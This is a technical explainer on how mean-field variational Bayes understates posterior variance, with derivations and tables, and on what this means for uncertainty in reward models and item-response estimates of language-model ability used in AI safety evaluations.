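# Mean-field variational Bayes, understated posterior variance, and overconfidence in AI safety estimates

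## Posterior distributions, variational approximation and the safety estimates that use them

Mean-field variational Bayes is a method of approximate statistical inference. Bayesian statistics represents knowledge about unknown quantities as a probability distribution over them, and for large models that distribution usually takes too much computation to find exactly. The mean-field method replaces it with a simpler distribution in which the unknowns are all independent of one another. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, trace this simplification to physics, where it made models of ferromagnets tractable.

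AI researchers fit approximate distributions of this general kind to learn reward models, which are trained on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs, and to estimate how capable an AI system is from its answers to test questions. Both uses bear on safety. In each, the approximation gives a best estimate and a spread around it. The best estimate is usually about right, but *Variational Inference*, a widely used review by Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), warns that the method generally understates the spread.

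### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a developer gives an AI system 20 test questions and wants to know θ, the share of all such questions that the system would answer correctly. The prior is a distribution over θ that describes what the developer knows before the test. With no reason to favour any value, a flat prior from 0 to 1 will do. The likelihood is the probability of the observed answers for each possible value of θ. For S correct answers out of N it is θ^S (1 − θ)^(N − S). Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the product so that it sums to one:

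p(θ | data) = p(θ) p(data | θ) / p(data)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over the unknown given the data. Here it is exactly a Beta distribution, one of a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends using this posterior for small tests.

If the system gets all 20 questions right, the posterior mean is 0.95, and 95% of the posterior probability lies between 0.84 and 0.999, a range called a 95% credible interval. The more common error bar is based on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many observations are roughly normally distributed. Its width is calculated from the variation among the answers, which is zero here, so a developer who relied on it would be certain after 20 questions that the system was perfect.

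An interval labelled "95%" may not contain the true value 95% of the time. The share of cases in which it does is its coverage, which Bowyer and colleagues measured by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies from a flat distribution, generated 200 sets of answers for each accuracy at test sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained it only 92.5% of the time. The credible intervals achieved their stated coverage at every size, but the set-up favoured them because the true accuracies came from the same flat distribution that the prior assumed, and the posterior was exact. An interval from an approximate posterior has no such guarantee. If a reference posterior is available, either exact or from long sampling runs, a more direct check is to measure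 how much of its mass falls inside the approximate interval.

More data reduce the uncertainty about a parameter but not the noise in the outcome. A system that answers 10 of 20 questions correctly has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.10 on its accuracy. If it answers 100 of 200 correctly, the figure falls to 0.035, but the next answer is still about as likely to be wrong as right. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), where AI models are the test takers, uncertainty about a model's ability fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions. The variance discussed below comes from limited data. "Predictive variance" means the variance in a prediction that comes from uncertainty about the parameters, excluding the noise in the outcome.

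### Approximating a posterior by optimisation

Posteriors can be hard to compute because of the denominator of Bayes' rule. This term, the evidence p(data), is the likelihood averaged over every parameter value allowed by the prior. The average is easy to compute with one unknown, but with many it is an integral with one dimension per unknown, and often no formula exists. Blei and colleagues give the example of sorting n observations into K clusters whose centres are unknown. The evidence is then a sum of K^n integrals, one for each way of assigning observations to clusters. Each integral is simple, but 5 clusters and 100 observations already require about 10^70 of them. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey, reports that exact posteriors for language models often cannot be computed in practice.

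Variational inference replaces the integral with a search. The statistician picks a family of manageable distributions q and looks for the member closest to the posterior p. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

reverse KL: KL(q||p) = the average over q of log(q/p)

forward KL: KL(p||q) = the average over p of log(p/q)

Neither divergence is ever negative, and each is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Otherwise the two divergences generally differ. Suppose p gives two outcomes equal probability and q gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The reverse KL is then 0.37 and the forward KL is 0.51. If q instead puts all its probability on the first outcome, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69 (the logarithm of 2), while the forward KL becomes infinite, because q gives zero probability to an outcome that has probability 0.5 under p. Standard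 variational inference understates the posterior's spread because it minimises the reverse KL, under which leaving out part of the posterior carries a finite penalty.

Computing the reverse KL directly would require the posterior, which is the thing nobody has. A few lines of algebra get round this. Write z for the unknowns, x for the data and E_q for an average over q. Since p(z | x) = p(z, x) / p(x),

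KL(q||p) = E_q[log q(z)] − E_q[log p(z, x)] + log p(x)

The last term is the logarithm of the evidence. It is unknown, but it does not depend on q. The other two terms, with their signs reversed, make up a quantity that can be computed:

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(z, x)] − E_q[log q(z)]

Substituting gives log p(x) = ELBO(q) + KL(q||p). The left side does not depend on q, so maximising the ELBO minimises the reverse KL. Because the KL divergence cannot be negative, the ELBO can never exceed log p(x), which is why it is called the evidence lower bound. Computing the ELBO requires only the prior and the likelihood, which the modeller has already specified.

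### The mean-field family

What remains is the choice of family. The mean-field family consists of products with one factor for each unknown:

q(z) = q₁(z₁) × q₂(z₂) × … × q_m(z_m)

Each factor can have any shape, so the family is less crude than it looks. What the product cannot represent is correlation between unknowns.

Mean-field approximation is attractive because it needs less computation. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 2,000 mathematics questions to 35 language models and estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, 2,035 unknowns in all. They maximised the ELBO using a mean-field Gaussian, which has 2,035 means and 2,035 variances to fit. A Gaussian that allowed every correlation would have the same number of means but more than two million variances and covariances.

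Coordinate ascent, one of two common ways to do the fitting, updates one factor at a time while holding the others fixed. The best new factor for unknown j is proportional to the exponential of the average log joint density, with the average taken over the current factors of all the other unknowns. Each update raises the ELBO or leaves it unchanged, so the procedure reaches a local maximum, which may not be the global one. Blei and colleagues ran it from ten random starting points on the same image data and reached ten different ELBO values.

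Gradient-based fitting suits models for which those averages have no formula. The algorithm writes each unknown as a mean plus a standard deviation times a standard normal draw, computes the gradient of the log joint density at the drawn values, and moves the means and standard deviations slightly uphill. The University of Helsinki's course text *Variational inference* applies this to 100 normally distributed observations with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean. With a single unknown there is nothing to factorise, and the fitted posterior's standard deviation of 0.0996 is close to the exact value of 0.0999.

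The mean-field approximation loses accuracy when several unknowns depend on each other. It then tends to understate the marginal variance, which is the variance of one parameter with all the others averaged out. The margin of error in a statement such as "this model's ability is 1.2, give or take 0.3" is based on this variance. Running the fit for longer does not help because, according to the University of Helsinki text, the result never converges to the exact posterior.

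### Other ways to get a spread

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples by a long random walk through the possible parameter values. The rules of the walk make the distribution of visited values approach the posterior. MCMC is slower than variational inference but exact in the limit, so many of the reference posteriors used to check other methods come from it.

The Laplace approximation finds the most probable parameter values, centres a Gaussian on them, and derives its covariance from the curvature of the log posterior at that point. The full curvature matrix of a neural network is too large to handle, so *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) applies the method only to the final layers of a trained network.

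An ensemble is a set of models trained separately from different random starting points, and the disagreement among them is used to estimate uncertainty. Ensembles lack a fully Bayesian interpretation, as *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges, but they tend to give better uncertainty estimates than dropout sampling.

Dropout sampling switches off a random selection of a network's units on every pass, during both training and prediction. The variation in outputs across repeated passes serves as the estimate of spread and requires no extra training.

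### Two logistic models

Most of the safety estimates discussed here come from two small formulas. Both use the logistic function, σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)), which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.50 at a = 0, 0.73 at a = 1 and 0.88 at a = 2.

The Bradley-Terry model describes choices between pairs. If answer A has reward r_A and answer B has reward r_B, the chance that a judge prefers A is

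P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the standard reward model from this formula. Developers collect pairs of answers, have a person choose one from each pair, and train a network to score the chosen answer higher. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses the same formula as the likelihood in Bayes' rule to infer how much weight one user puts on each of several rewards, and samples the posterior by MCMC. MCMC is practical here because the unknowns are the reward weights and a temperature (a number that governs how consistently the user picks the higher-scoring answer) rather than all the parameters of a network.

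The Rasch model describes answers to test questions. If an AI model has ability θ and a question has difficulty d,

P(correct answer) = σ(θ − d)

It is the simplest model in item response theory, a branch of educational measurement now applied to language models as well as students. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses easiness instead of difficulty, which only flips a sign. Richer versions add more numbers for each question, such as how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Item response theory estimates ability separately from difficulty, which a plain percentage score does not. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), for instance, can therefore compare a model's ability across languages without differences in question difficulty distorting the comparison.

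Both formulas depend only on differences between parameters. In the Rasch model, adding one to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted answers the same, so only the prior fixes the overall level. The parameters are therefore correlated in the posterior. If the questions are harder than the best estimate, the models that answered them must also be more able than estimated. A product of independent factors cannot represent this correlation.

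### Where a safety decision depends on the spread

Understated posterior variance doesn't matter much for some purposes. Li and colleagues needed only a difficulty score for each question, so they used the posterior means and ignored the variances. Their results would have been the same even if those variances had been half what they should have been.

Other uses depend on the variance directly. Mandujano Reyes estimated the abilities of 12 language models from a pool of 29,309 benchmark questions, then estimated the probability that one model in each pair was more able than the other. Only 2 of the 66 pairs passed 95% in either direction. More would have passed if the variance had been understated. Suppose two models' estimated abilities differ by 1, each with an independent standard deviation of 0.5. The probability that the higher-ranked model is more able is 92%. Halving both standard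 deviations raises it to 99.8%, with no new data and no change in either estimate. In a test of whether a new model is more dangerous than its predecessor, that increase would turn an unclear result into a yes.

Evaluators can also use the posterior's spread to decide how much evidence to collect. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring two models different only when their credible intervals do not overlap, and sampling more answers until the intervals are narrow enough. This rule is sensible for the exact posterior the paper uses, but evaluators who applied it to an approximate posterior that is too narrow would stop testing too early.

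Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that a standard Bradley-Terry reward model outputs a single score with no measure of uncertainty. Developers can get a variance from an ensemble or a Bayesian final layer and subtract it as a penalty from scores that look unreliable. The penalty helps only if the variance tracks the reward model's real uncertainty.

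If a safety decision relies on the spread of a mean-field approximation, is that spread too small, and is it small enough to change the decision? The first question has a mathematical answer for simple posteriors. No published work appears to compare a mean-field posterior with a reference posterior for the parameters of a language-model reward model, so any argument about those models has to rest on theory and on measurements in similar models.

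## Theory: why a factorised approximation understates the spread of each parameter

If two parameters have a Gaussian posterior with means 0, variances 1 and correlation 0.9, the density forms a narrow ridge along the diagonal where the parameters are equal. The density at (1, 1), on the ridge, is about 13,000 times the density at (1, −1), well off it. A product of two independent Gaussians centred at zero, with equal variances, has the same density at both points. If the product is wide enough to cover the ends of the ridge, it also covers the regions on either side, where the posterior density is very low.

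Covering that ground adds a lot to the reverse KL, which is the average over q of log(q/p), because the logarithm is large where q has mass and p has almost none. Leaving out a region where p has mass adds very little, because the average gives almost no weight to places where q has almost no mass. The best product is therefore a small round one in the middle of the ridge that leaves the ends uncovered. A product with the correct variances of 1 has a reverse KL of 3.43. Shrinking both variances to 0.19 lowers it to 0.83, the minimum for any product. The forward KL, which averages log(p/q) over p, is 0.83 for the wide product and 3.43 for the narrow one.

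### The Gaussian case

The figure of 0.19 comes from a general formula. Let the posterior over n parameters be Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Let q be Gaussian with mean ν and a diagonal covariance matrix Ψ. Then

KL(q||p) = ½ [ (ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ) + trace(ΨΣ⁻¹) − log |ΨΣ⁻¹| − n ]

Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, minimise this in two steps, and credit Turner and Sahani with an earlier statement of the result. Only the first term contains ν, and it is zero when ν = μ, so the fitted mean is exactly right. Because Ψ is diagonal, the rest splits into one piece per parameter, ½ [Ψᵢᵢ (Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ − log Ψᵢᵢ], plus a constant. Setting the derivative of each piece to zero gives

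Ψᵢᵢ = 1 / (Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

The diagonal entries of the precision matrix Σ⁻¹ are the marginal precisions. The best product has the same marginal precisions as the posterior but generally not the same marginal variances, because inverting a matrix and then taking its diagonal generally gives a different result from inverting each diagonal entry.

When the posterior is Gaussian, restricting q to Gaussian factors does not change the result. The log joint density is then quadratic in each unknown, and when coordinate ascent averages it over the other factors, the coefficient on the square is −½ (Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ whatever those factors are. Every update therefore produces a Gaussian factor with variance 1/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, even if the modeller allows factors of any shape.

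If all the parameters except number i are held fixed, the posterior for parameter i is a Gaussian with variance exactly 1/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, which is the mean-field variance. The mean-field margin of error for a parameter is therefore the margin that would be correct if we knew the true values of all the others.

Margossian and colleagues use the law of total variance to show that this can never exceed the marginal variance. For any parameter zᵢ,

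Σᵢᵢ = average of Var(zᵢ | the others) + variance of Mean(zᵢ | the others)

For a Gaussian, the first term on the right is 1/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ. The second cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the best guess for zᵢ stays the same whatever values the other parameters take. The mean-field fit keeps only the first term, and the share of variance it drops is the R² of a linear regression of zᵢ on all the other parameters.

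### How large the error is

With two parameters of unit variance and correlation 0.9, both diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹ are 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, so each parameter's fitted variance is 1/5.26 = 0.19. The fitted standard deviation is 0.44, so the nominal 95% interval runs from −0.85 to 0.85 instead of −1.96 to 1.96 and contains about 61% of the posterior mass.

More parameters make matters worse. If every pair among n parameters has the same correlation ε, the formula from Margossian and Saul for the ratio of fitted to true variance is

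Ψᵢᵢ / Σᵢᵢ = (1 − ε)(1 + (n − 1)ε) / (1 + (n − 2)ε)

which tends to 1 − ε as n grows. The table applies it to three correlations. Each cell has the variance ratio first and then, in brackets, the posterior mass inside a nominal 95% interval.

| Correlation between every pair | 2 parameters | 10 parameters | Limit for very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 (94%) | 0.76 (91%) | 0.70 (90%) |
| 0.5 | 0.75 (91%) | 0.55 (85%) | 0.50 (83%) |
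| 0.9 | 0.19 (61%) | 0.11 (49%) | 0.10 (46%) |

At a correlation of 0.3, a nominal 95% interval holds 90% of the posterior mass, an error that would change few decisions. At 0.9, the interval is close to useless. The theory therefore gives no single figure for how overconfident mean-field inference is, because that depends on the posterior correlations, which vary from one model to the next.

Equal correlations can arise in realistic models. Margossian and Saul note that models of exchangeable data, where the order of the units carries no information, can produce covariance matrices with blocks of this form. In the Rasch model, only the prior fixes the overall level, and uncertainty about that level creates some positive correlation among all the abilities. The strength of this correlation depends on the prior and on the numbers of models and questions.

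### A small divergence can hide a large error in the variances

A low value of the minimised divergence does not indicate that the variances are accurate. The reason involves a second measure of spread, entropy, which is the average of minus the log density. For a Gaussian, entropy equals half the logarithm of |Σ|, the determinant of the covariance matrix, plus a constant. Statisticians call |Σ| the generalised variance, and it measures the volume that the whole distribution occupies.

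Margossian and Saul split the entropy error of the mean-field fit into two parts. With C for the correlation matrix of the posterior,

entropy of p − entropy of q = ½ Σᵢ log(Σᵢᵢ / Ψᵢᵢ) − ½ log(1 / |C|)

where the Σ before the first logarithm denotes a sum over parameters. The first part is "shrinkage": each variance that is too small lowers the entropy of q. The second is "delinkage": correlations squeeze the posterior into a smaller volume, and q, which has none, escapes the squeeze. Neither part is ever negative, so they work against each other. Shrinkage always wins when the posterior is a correlated Gaussian, because the difference between the parts equals the minimised reverse KL.

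As the number of parameters grows, a factorised approximation can improve as measured by reverse KL per parameter while its error bars on individual parameters get worse. Here the reverse KL is the entropy lost by shrinking the variances minus the entropy gained by ignoring the correlations, and the first can be only slightly larger than the second. In the two-parameter example, with a correlation of 0.9, they are 1.66 and 0.83, which gives a reverse KL of 0.42 per parameter. With 100 parameters and the same correlation, they are 114.6 and 111.7, a gap of 2.9, or 0.03 per parameter. The ratio of approximate to true variance, meanwhile, drops from 0.19 to 0.10. Margossian and Saul prove that when all pairs of parameters have the same correlation ε, the gap per parameter goes to zero as the number of parameters grows, while every variance stays too small by a factor that tends to 1 − ε.

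The physicists who first used mean-field approximations wanted to calculate the free energy, which is closely tied to entropy. For some systems with long-range interactions, the approximation gives the exact free energy in the limit of many particles. A statistician who reports a margin of error for one parameter instead needs the spread of that parameter's posterior distribution.

### What a product can and cannot match

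Margossian and colleagues formalised this conflict as an impossibility theorem. If a posterior's parameters are correlated, a factorised approximation can match at most one of three things: the marginal variances, the marginal precisions, or the generalised variance. The theorem depends only on the two covariance matrices, so it holds for non-Gaussian distributions and however q is chosen.

By the law of total variance, Σᵢᵢ is at least 1/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ for every parameter and strictly greater for at least one. A factorised approximation has no correlations, so each of its precisions is one over the corresponding variance. If it matches the posterior's variances, at least one of its precisions is therefore too small, while matching the posterior's precisions makes at least one variance too small.

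The second fact is Hadamard's inequality: the determinant of a covariance matrix with correlations is smaller than the product of its diagonal entries. The two are equal for a factorised q, so a q with the right marginal variances has a generalised variance (the determinant of its covariance matrix) that is too large. Applying the inequality to Σ⁻¹ shows that a q with the right precisions has a generalised variance that is too small. A factorised q therefore can't match more than one of the marginal variances, the precisions and the generalised variance when the parameters are correlated.

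The choice of divergence determines which of the three, if any, the approximation matches. Besides the two KL divergences, Margossian and colleagues study the Rényi divergences, a family with an index α that runs from the reverse KL as α approaches 0 to the forward KL as α approaches 1. They also study score-based divergences, which compare the slopes of log q and log p. Their formulas give the following results for the example with correlation 0.9.

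| Divergence minimised | Fitted variance (true value 1) | What q matches | Posterior mass in nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based, averaged over q | 0.10 | none of the three | 47% |
| Reverse KL | 0.19 | marginal precisions | 61% |
| Rényi, α = ½ | 0.44 | generalised variance | 80% |
| Forward KL | 1.00 | marginal variances | 95% |
| Score-based, averaged over p | 1.81 | none of the three | 99% |

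The rows follow the same order for any correlated Gaussian posterior and any factorised Gaussian q. Moving down the list never lowers any parameter's fitted variance and raises at least one. Within the Rényi family, a higher α has the same effect. With three or more parameters and strong enough correlations, minimising the score-based divergences at the two ends of the list can drive a fitted variance to zero or to infinity.

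The forward KL is better suited to giving accurate margins of error, but it is hard to use because it averages over p, the distribution that nobody can compute. Margossian and colleagues obtained their forward-KL fits by running MCMC for a long time and using its means and variances, which loses the speed of a variational approximation. A Rényi divergence with an intermediate α is easier to estimate in principle, but the estimates are noisy, especially with many parameters and with α near 1. The α that matches the generalised variance also changes with the number of parameters and their correlations, so no single value can be recommended.

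In 2023 Margossian and Saul called KL(p||q) "reverse", but a year later Margossian and colleagues called it "forward". The order of p and q is therefore a more reliable way to identify the direction than the name.

### Two causes, and a target with two peaks

For a Gaussian posterior, understating the marginal variances requires both a factorised q and the reverse KL divergence. If q could be any Gaussian, with all its correlations free, minimising the reverse KL would bring it to zero and recover the posterior exactly, including every variance. If q were still factorised but fitted by minimising the forward KL, the marginal variances would also be right, though the correlations would still be missing.

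For other posteriors, the reverse KL can understate variance in a different way, and sometimes by much more, even when there is no correlation to ignore. Suppose a single parameter has a posterior p that is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −5 and 5. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 26. If we approximate p with a single Gaussian q that has the correct mean and variance, q puts much of its mass between the peaks, where p is close to zero, and the reverse KL is about 3.7. If q instead copies the right-hand peak and ignores the left, the reverse KL is log 2, about 0.69, because q is twice as high as p near that peak. Minimising the reverse KL therefore favours the second fit, which has a variance of 1 instead of 26 and a mean of 5 instead of 0.

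As the peaks move further apart, the KL divergence for a fit that drops one of them stays at 0.69, while the true variance grows with the square of the distance, so there is no upper limit on how much the fit can understate the variance. Margossian and Saul observed this collapse onto one peak when they fitted a factorised Gaussian to a mixture of two well-separated Gaussians in two dimensions. When the peaks are equal, the starting point of the optimisation determines which one the fit keeps.

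In the one-parameter example, the problem comes from q's Gaussian shape, since a q of unrestricted shape could have two peaks. With two parameters, factorisation can cause the problem even when the factors' shapes are unrestricted. Suppose the posterior has peaks at (−5, −5) and (5, 5). A product of two-peaked factors has four peaks, and half of its mass sits at (−5, 5) and (5, −5), where the posterior has almost none. Its reverse KL is about 21, compared with 0.69 for a product that covers only one of the posterior's peaks. A full-covariance Gaussian fixes the correlation problem completely but not this one, because it has only one peak.

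### When the centre is right

Mean-field inference also needs certain conditions to find the right centre, as the lost peak shows. *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families* (Margossian and Saul, 2025) gives one set that does not require a Gaussian posterior. Suppose the posterior is symmetric about a point, with equal density at equal distances on opposite sides, and the logarithm of its density is concave, which rules out separate peaks. Suppose also that q comes from a family such as the Gaussians, whose members are symmetric and differ only in location and scale. The q that minimises the reverse KL is then centred exactly at the posterior's point of symmetry, which is the mean if a mean exists.

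When q is centred at the point of symmetry, the gradient of the divergence with respect to the centre is an integral of the slope of log p weighted by q. The slopes on opposite sides of the centre are negatives of each other and have equal weights, so the integral is zero. Concavity then guarantees that this stationary point is the only minimum. The argument doesn't require q to have the right variance or correlations. In one demonstration, a factorised Gaussian exactly recovered the mean of a heavy-tailed posterior with a correlation of 0.9.

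The two-peaked posterior is symmetric about 0, so a Gaussian centred there is also a stationary point. Without concavity, that point need not be the minimum, and a Gaussian on one of the peaks fits better.

Real posteriors are rarely symmetric, though they can come close. The same authors ran a logistic regression with three coefficients on 0, 4 and 128 observations and compared the fitted means with long MCMC runs. The fitted means were accurate with no data, when the posterior is the symmetric prior, and with 128 observations, when it was very nearly symmetric. With 4 observations, the posterior for one coefficient was visibly lopsided and its fitted mean was less accurate. A safety estimate based on few answers or comparisons could therefore plausibly have an error in its centre as well as in its spread.

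### Large samples

Under the classical Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior of a well-behaved model with a fixed number of parameters approaches a Gaussian centred at the maximum likelihood estimate as the number of observations N grows. Its covariance is 1/N times the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the data constrain the parameters. Two papers extend the theorem to variational inference.

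In *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes*, Wang and Blei (2017) prove that under their conditions the mean-field posterior concentrates on the true parameter value as the data accumulate. A distribution with all its mass at one point factorises, so the mean-field family can represent this limit. The rescaled mean-field posterior, however, approaches the best factorised fit to a Gaussian. Wang and Blei state in their introduction that this fit recovers the marginal variance, but their lemma shows that it matches the precision instead, which makes the variance too small. They therefore warn that the credible intervals can have too little coverage.

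In *Statistical Inference in Mean-field Variational Bayes*, Han and Yang (2019) show that the mean of the mean-field posterior differs from the maximum likelihood estimate by an amount of order N^(−3/4), up to logarithmic factors. The posterior standard deviation shrinks more slowly, as N^(−1/2), so with enough data the error in the mean becomes negligible compared with the width of the credible interval.

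The error in the spread persists as data accumulates, because the true and fitted variances both fall in proportion to 1/N and their ratio settles at a constant. If the large-sample correlation between two parameters is 0.9, the fitted variance is 0.19 of the true one at both a thousand and a million observations. In large samples, an interval's true posterior probability also matches its coverage, so the nominal 95% interval would contain the true parameter value in about 61% of repeated data sets, even as more data makes the interval narrower.

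Han and Yang also found that latent variables make the understatement worse. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity attached to a single observation, such as the cluster that a data point belongs to. The mean-field approximation treats latent variables as independent of the model's parameters and so loses a further source of uncertainty. In the limiting variance, I + Iₛ replaces the Fisher information I, where Iₛ is the extra information about the parameters that the latent variables would provide if they were observed. This affects even a model with a single parameter. If Iₛ equals I, the fitted variance is half the true one, and a nominal 95% interval contains 83% of the posterior mass. Keeping all the model parameters in one correlated block would not help, because the approximation would still treat them as independent of the latent variables.

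The centre can also be wrong in large samples. Westling and McCormick (2019), in *Beyond prediction*, give an example with clusters of waiting times, where each cluster has its own unobserved rate. They estimate the model's parameters by maximising the variational lower bound, and they approximate each rate's conditional distribution with a log-normal, although the correct one is a gamma. If the rates follow an exponential distribution across clusters, the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood is constant. Both are then maximised at the same parameter values, and the estimate converges to the truth despite the wrong shape. If the rates follow a gamma distribution with two unknown parameters, the gap depends on one of the parameters, which shifts the maximum, and the estimate converges to a wrong value. The example shows that a variational point estimate needs its own justification,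 but it is not a counterexample to Han and Yang, because the error comes from the log-normal shape rather than factorisation, and the set-up has no posterior over the model's parameters.

### Tests on posteriors that are not Gaussian

With finite data, posteriors are only roughly Gaussian, so the guarantee for each individual variance no longer holds. Margossian and Saul compared factorised Gaussian fits with reference values for six non-Gaussian targets, including a disease map of Finland with 102 parameters and a genetic model with 305. The reference variances came from 16,000 MCMC draws, except for the two-peaked mixture, where a formula exists. Some fitted variances were too large, including some in Eight Schools, a standard test case that estimates the effect of a coaching programme at eight schools. But the ratio of true to fitted variance, averaged over each target's parameters, was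 above 1 for all six targets.

The same experiment included a second comparison that is more useful in practice, between the actual shrinkage and the shrinkage that the formula 1/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ predicts for a Gaussian with the same covariance as each posterior. The average shrinkage was close to this prediction for the five Bayesian models, but far greater for the two-peaked mixture. The formula was thus a fair guide to the average error in posteriors with no separate peaks, though a poor one for any particular parameter.

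Margossian and colleagues later tested their ordering of divergences on six targets, including a Gaussian as a control. The ordering of variances held for the Gaussian, for a crescent-shaped distribution over two parameters, and for a logistic regression with 25 parameters on German credit data. It failed for Eight Schools, for a model of radon levels in Minnesota homes, and for a stochastic volatility model, which describes a time series whose variability changes. The ordering of entropies held for all six, but the authors had no reliable way to calculate the true entropies and compared only the fitted ones.

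A broken ordering means that at least one pair of divergences gave variances in the wrong order for at least one parameter. This does not show that the reverse KL overstated any variance, because the pair need not include the forward KL, whose fit has the true variances.

In all three failures, the model contains an unknown scale parameter that controls how widely a group of other parameters can vary, and a Gaussian describes that kind of dependence badly. The logistic regression has no such parameter. The safety models differ in the same way, since a Bradley-Terry reward model with fixed features is a logistic regression, while an item response model that also learns how widely abilities vary is closer to Eight Schools. Six targets are too few to establish a general rule.

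### What theory of this kind cannot show

Every number derived above assumes a known posterior covariance. The formula computes variance ratios from correlations, and nobody has the correlations for the parameters of a large reward model. Margossian and Saul's upper bounds on the shrinkage need less information, but they still require the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the posterior correlation matrix, and that ratio is no easier to obtain for a network with billions of parameters.

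The conditions of the large-sample theorems exclude the models of most interest. Han and Yang assume independent observations, a fixed number of parameters and a Fisher information matrix with no flat directions. An unconstrained Rasch model violates the last condition because the data cannot determine the overall level of its parameters. It also violates the second, because each new question adds a parameter. Neural networks have many flat directions. They also have separate but equivalent peaks, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the outputs.

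Even where the conditions hold, the guarantee can be too weak to be useful at realistic sample sizes. Han and Yang bound the distance between the mean-field posterior and its Gaussian limit by a constant times (log N)^(d+3)/√N, where N is the number of observations and d is the number of parameters. With ten parameters and a million observations, that factor is about 7 × 10¹¹, so the bound doesn't show that the distance is small, though it may be.

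All these results concern the variance of one parameter at a time, but a reward score or a forecast of test performance depends on many parameters. The correlations that the mean-field fit ignores can raise or lower the variance of such a prediction, so the fit can overstate a prediction's variance even when it understates the variance of every parameter.

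## Theory: when predictions get too much variance instead of too little

A mean-field fit to two parameters with variance 1 and correlation 0.9 gives each of them a variance of 0.19. Because the fit has no correlation, their sum and their difference both get a variance of 0.38. The true variances are 3.8 for the sum and 0.2 for the difference, so the fit understates the first by a factor of 10 and overstates the second by a factor of 1.9.

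For equal variances and any correlation ρ, the ratios of mean-field to true variance are

sum: 2(1 − ρ²) / 2(1 + ρ) = 1 − ρ

difference: 2(1 − ρ²) / 2(1 − ρ) = 1 + ρ

At ρ = 0.9, the fit's nominal 95% intervals contain about 46% of the posterior mass for the sum and 99% for the difference. If ρ is negative, the fit overstates the variance of the sum and understates that of the difference.

These ratios combine two errors. The mean-field fit makes each parameter's variance too small, which always lowers the variance of a weighted sum. It also leaves out the cross terms that come from correlations, which lowers the variance if those terms are positive and raises it if they are negative. *Functional Bias and Tangent-Space Geometry in Variational Inference* (Plummer, 2026) shows that the missing cross terms cause most of the error when the approximation is close to the posterior. At ρ = 0.1,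 they contribute 0.2 to the error in the sum's variance, while the shrunken variances contribute only 0.02. At ρ = 0.9, both matter, contributing 1.8 and 1.62 respectively.

With more parameters, the errors for sums and differences become very unequal. If every pair among n parameters has correlation ε, the ratio of mean-field to exact variance is 1 + ε/(1 + (n − 2)ε) for the difference between any two and (1 − ε)/(1 + (n − 2)ε) for the sum of all n. For ten parameters with a correlation of 0.5, the ratio is 1.10 for a difference, 0.10 for the total and 0.55 for a single parameter. As n grows, the ratio tends to 1 for a difference and 0 for the total. If the abilities of many AI models are correlated mainly because the overall level of the scale is uncertain, a mean-field fit can therefore give roughly the right variance for the gap between two models while understating the variance of each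 ability.

Goplerud, Papaspiliopoulos and Zanella (2023), in *Partially factorized variational inference for high-dimensional mixed models*, measure the worst understatement with an "uncertainty quantification fraction", the smallest ratio of approximate to true variance over all weighted sums of the parameters. For two parameters with equal variances and correlation ρ, it is 1 − |ρ|. They prove that it never exceeds 1 for a Gaussian posterior, and that the number of steps coordinate ascent needs grows in proportion to one over the fraction. The fraction doesn't reflect weighted sums whose variance the fit overstates, which can be the ones that matter most in regression.

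### How the errors balance in linear regression

In linear regression, a prediction is a weighted sum of parameters, with the input's features as the weights. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, work out which of these sums get too much variance. Their model is

y = θᵀx + noise

with n parameters θ, N observations and Gaussian noise of known variance σ². The prior is spherical: the parameters are independent with mean 0 and the same known variance, 1/α. With the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X, the exact posterior is Gaussian with covariance

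Σ = (XᵀX/σ² + αI)⁻¹

For an input x, the exact predictive variance is xᵀΣx and the mean-field one is xᵀΨx, where Ψ is the diagonal covariance that matches the posterior's marginal precisions. Both posteriors have the same mean, so their predictions differ only in variance.

The analysis uses the eigenvectors of Σ, a set of perpendicular directions in parameter space along which the posterior has no correlation. The posterior variance along each direction is the eigenvalue, λ. In the two-parameter example, the eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference, with eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1 (for directions of length 1). Odgers and colleagues show that each fitted variance is a weighted harmonic mean of the eigenvalues:

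1/Ψᵢᵢ = wᵢ₁/λ₁ + wᵢ₂/λ₂ + … + wᵢₙ/λₙ

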